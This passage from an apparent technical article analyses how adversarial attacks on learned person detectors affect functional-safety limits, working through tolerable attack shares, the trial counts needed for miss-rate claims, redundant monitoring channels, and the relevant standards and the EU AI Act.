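| Measured miss rate under attack | Ordinary use | Every demand attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | within the limit, if λ ≤ A holds | undecided, since a stronger attack may succeed more often |
| 60% | undecided, since λ may be far lower | over the limit |

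The survey's attack results belong in the bottom row. They show that these classifiers would fail the standards under constant attack, but not that dust or lens flare would make them fail at a similar rate. In the PRBench tests, weak random noise rarely fooled a network that AutoAttack fooled on every image. Meyers also concludes in the thesis that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how a system performs against real attackers.

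### How many attacks the limit leaves room for

Most systems face some attacks, but not on every demand. Averaging over attacked and ordinary demands, as in the previous section, and solving for the share π of attacked demands gives the largest share that a limit L allows:

π = (L − λ)/(m − λ),

where m is the miss rate on attacked demands. The table uses a limit of 0.01 and an ordinary miss rate of 0.001.

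| Miss rate under attack (m) | Tolerable share of attacked demands |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% |

These shares show how many attacks the function could face without exceeding its failure limit, so an operator only has to judge whether attacks will stay below that number. They don't predict how many attacks will happen.

Here, making the detector more robust helps far more than improving it on ordinary inputs. From the middle row, halving the miss rate under attack raises the tolerable share from 1.8% to 3.6%, while halving the ordinary miss rate raises it only to 1.9%. If a detector's ordinary miss rate is already close to the limit, reducing that rate helps more and should come first. At an ordinary miss rate of 0.009, for example, the tolerable share is only 0.2%.

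A share can be hard to judge where demands are rare, because a single attack then makes up a large part of them. If people enter a guarded area by accident once a year and somebody attacks the detector once every ten years, attacks make up 9% of demands, twice the highest share in the table. It is easier to count events per year in such cases:

h = dλ + am,

where h is the rate of hazardous events, d the rate of ordinary demands and a the rate of attacks.

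In the first section's example, a person entered the area once every two years, and the operator could accept one unprotected entry in 500 years, or 0.002 a year. With an ordinary miss rate of 0.001, ordinary entries account for 0.0005 of that limit, which leaves 0.0015 for attacks. If half of all attacks succeed, the operator can tolerate 0.003 attacks a year, or one in about 330 years, and few operators could guarantee that attacks will be that rare.

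### How many trials the claim needs

The miss rates in these formulas come from tests, and a small test can't show that a miss rate is low. If a detector misses nothing in n independent trials, the highest miss rate p compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

so p is roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
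| 100 | 3.0% |
| 331 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% |

The main test by Liang and colleagues used 331 images. A detector that found the person in every image could still have a miss rate of 0.9%, which would take up nearly all of a 1% limit. Supporting a miss rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, or about 4,700 with one miss.

Showing that the aircraft's system misses no more than 1 sign in 5,000 would take about 15,000 approaches without a failure. The 12 images of one approach count as a single trial, because they show the same sign in the same light. Pai also calculates that estimating the miss rate per image to within 0.012, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error, takes 26,393 independent images.

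Measuring failures per second does not avoid the need for ten million or more test images, contrary to the 2023 survey's claim, because dividing by time adds no information about how often the classifier errs. The survey's results come from attacks on 100 images per configuration, and even a classifier that made no errors under all 100 attacks could have a true failure rate of 3%.

A larger sample also can't make up for a weak attack. If one patch fails in all 3,000 trials, that patch probably succeeds less than 0.1% of the time under the same conditions, but a different patch might succeed half the time.

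### Adding a second channel

A second channel is another sensor or model that can stop the machine by itself. The 2023 survey left out separate attack detectors, partly on the grounds that IEC 61508 requires every component to meet the limit in isolation. That seems mistaken, since the integrity level applies to the whole safety function. Pai points out that the single channel in his aircraft system leads to stricter limits for its parts than a redundant design would.

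The monitor for missed people that Zimmermann and colleagues published in March 2026 could serve as a second channel if the vehicle also stopped whenever the monitor rejected an image. With the monitor, the detector's recall rose from 64.3% over all images to 84.5% in accepted images. These figures limit the share of people that both channels miss, although they don't give the monitor's own miss rate, because the 84.5% excludes people in rejected images. If a share q of all people is in accepted images, the detector finds 0.845q of all people there, which can't exceed the 0.643 it finds in total. So q is at most 0.76, and at most 0.155 × 0.76, or 12%, of all people are both undetected and in an accepted image, compared with the 36% that the detector misses without the monitor.

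The benefit shrinks on unfamiliar images. On six collections that include sketches, tattoos and bad weather, recall rose only from 29.1% to 34.2% on average, with the monitor's threshold unchanged. In bad weather it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. These results contradict the paper's own conclusion, which gives a recall of 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images.

As with the joint success rate for an attack detector, the probability that both channels miss a person is the person detector's miss rate times the monitor's miss rate on the people that detector missed.

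Suppose each channel misses 10% of people. If the misses are independent, 1% of people go undetected by both channels. If the monitor misses half of the people whom the detector misses, the figure is 5%, and if both always miss the same people, it is 10%. Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only when the misses are independent. This is unlikely when two models process the same image, because darkness or a pillar in front of the person affects both.

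An attacker can make the dependence worse. The monitor relies on the detector's internal features, so a patch that changes them also changes what the monitor receives. The changed features might disagree with those of the general-purpose image model and raise an alarm, or the attacker might optimise the patch to keep the two in agreement. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't test attacks, but they warn that a change designed to fool both models could get past the monitor. In image classification, an adaptive attack of this kind raised the joint success rate against Yun and colleagues' attack detector from 0.7% to 79.3%.

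The next table shows how much this matters. It uses the same limit of 0.01 and ordinary miss rate of 0.001, and assumes that the detector alone misses half of all attacked people.

| Share of those misses that the monitor also lets through | Miss rate of both channels under attack | Tolerable share of attacked demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all | 0.50 | 1.8% |
| half | 0.25 | 3.6% |
| one in ten | 0.05 | 18% |

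If a monitor lets through 10% of the detector's misses in ordinary images, using the bottom row is justified only when the attack doesn't change the monitor's performance. A laser scanner is more likely to be independent of the detector than a second image model is, because it measures distance and doesn't respond to the pattern on a shirt the way a camera does. It still has its own weaknesses, and thick fog can affect the scanner and the camera at once.

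### Whether an attack has a frequency

A serious objection to all of these calculations is that they treat attacks as events with a rate. Engineers can measure the rate at which parts wear out and expect it to continue, but attackers choose when to act and learn from each other, so the past rate of attacks can be a poor guide to the future. A detector might face no attacks for five years, until somebody posts a shirt pattern that defeats it online and hundreds of people print the pattern within a week.

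Khlaaf gives a reason to keep safety and security analysis apart: safety is about preventing a system from harming its surroundings, whereas security is about preventing hostile surroundings from harming the system. Khlaaf's objection to treating the failures of learned models as random also applies to fault trees. On this view, an attack success rate should be left out of Pai's calculation and given to a security team.

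*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes one form of security analysis. The owner of a system fills in a questionnaire about one kind of attacker, such as an employee or a customer. The answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, describe how easily this attacker could manipulate the inputs and how severe the consequences would be. The software combines the answers with success rates from published research and ranks the attacks by risk.

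Such a ranking helps an operator decide what to fix first, but a risk score isn't a probability that can go into a fault tree. The method also takes attack success rates from many different studies, so a high score may partly reflect a generous definition of success or a low confidence threshold.

The objection is convincing against any fixed value of π, because an engineer who wrote "0.5% of demands attacked" into a safety case would usually have no evidence for it. But the tolerable share is still useful, because it can be calculated without a forecast and gives the security team a target for their measures. At a fenced site with 40 known employees, keeping attacks below 1.8% of demands may be plausible. On a public street, nobody controls what passers-by wear, and a cautious operator would require the function to meet its limit even if every demand were an attack.

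Treating adversarial attacks only as a security problem would leave a gap, because a person the vehicle doesn't detect is in the same danger whatever the cause. Khlaaf similarly argues that a threat can count as a type of hazard and that a safety analysis can include the results of threat modelling.

### What standards and law require

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) applies functional safety to learned models. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469 lists resilience to adversarial and malicious inputs among the risk factors of AI systems, and redundancy and diversity among the measures to control them. Its stated purpose is to make developers aware of such risks and the methods available.

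Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, explains that the document is a technical report, which offers guidance and sets no requirements for developers. It may still matter, because courts and other organisations take such documents as evidence of good professional practice. Ladkin adds that using statistical methods to evaluate safety-related software is controversial. An assessor might therefore reject a calculated miss rate even if the sample was large enough.

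Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to change the systems' outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The article also lists technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve robustness. But it sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't specify how strong the attacks in a test should be.

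These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 according to The National Law Review, postponed them to these dates. Cars and civil aircraft have their own approval laws, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to them only indirectly, through future rules under those laws.
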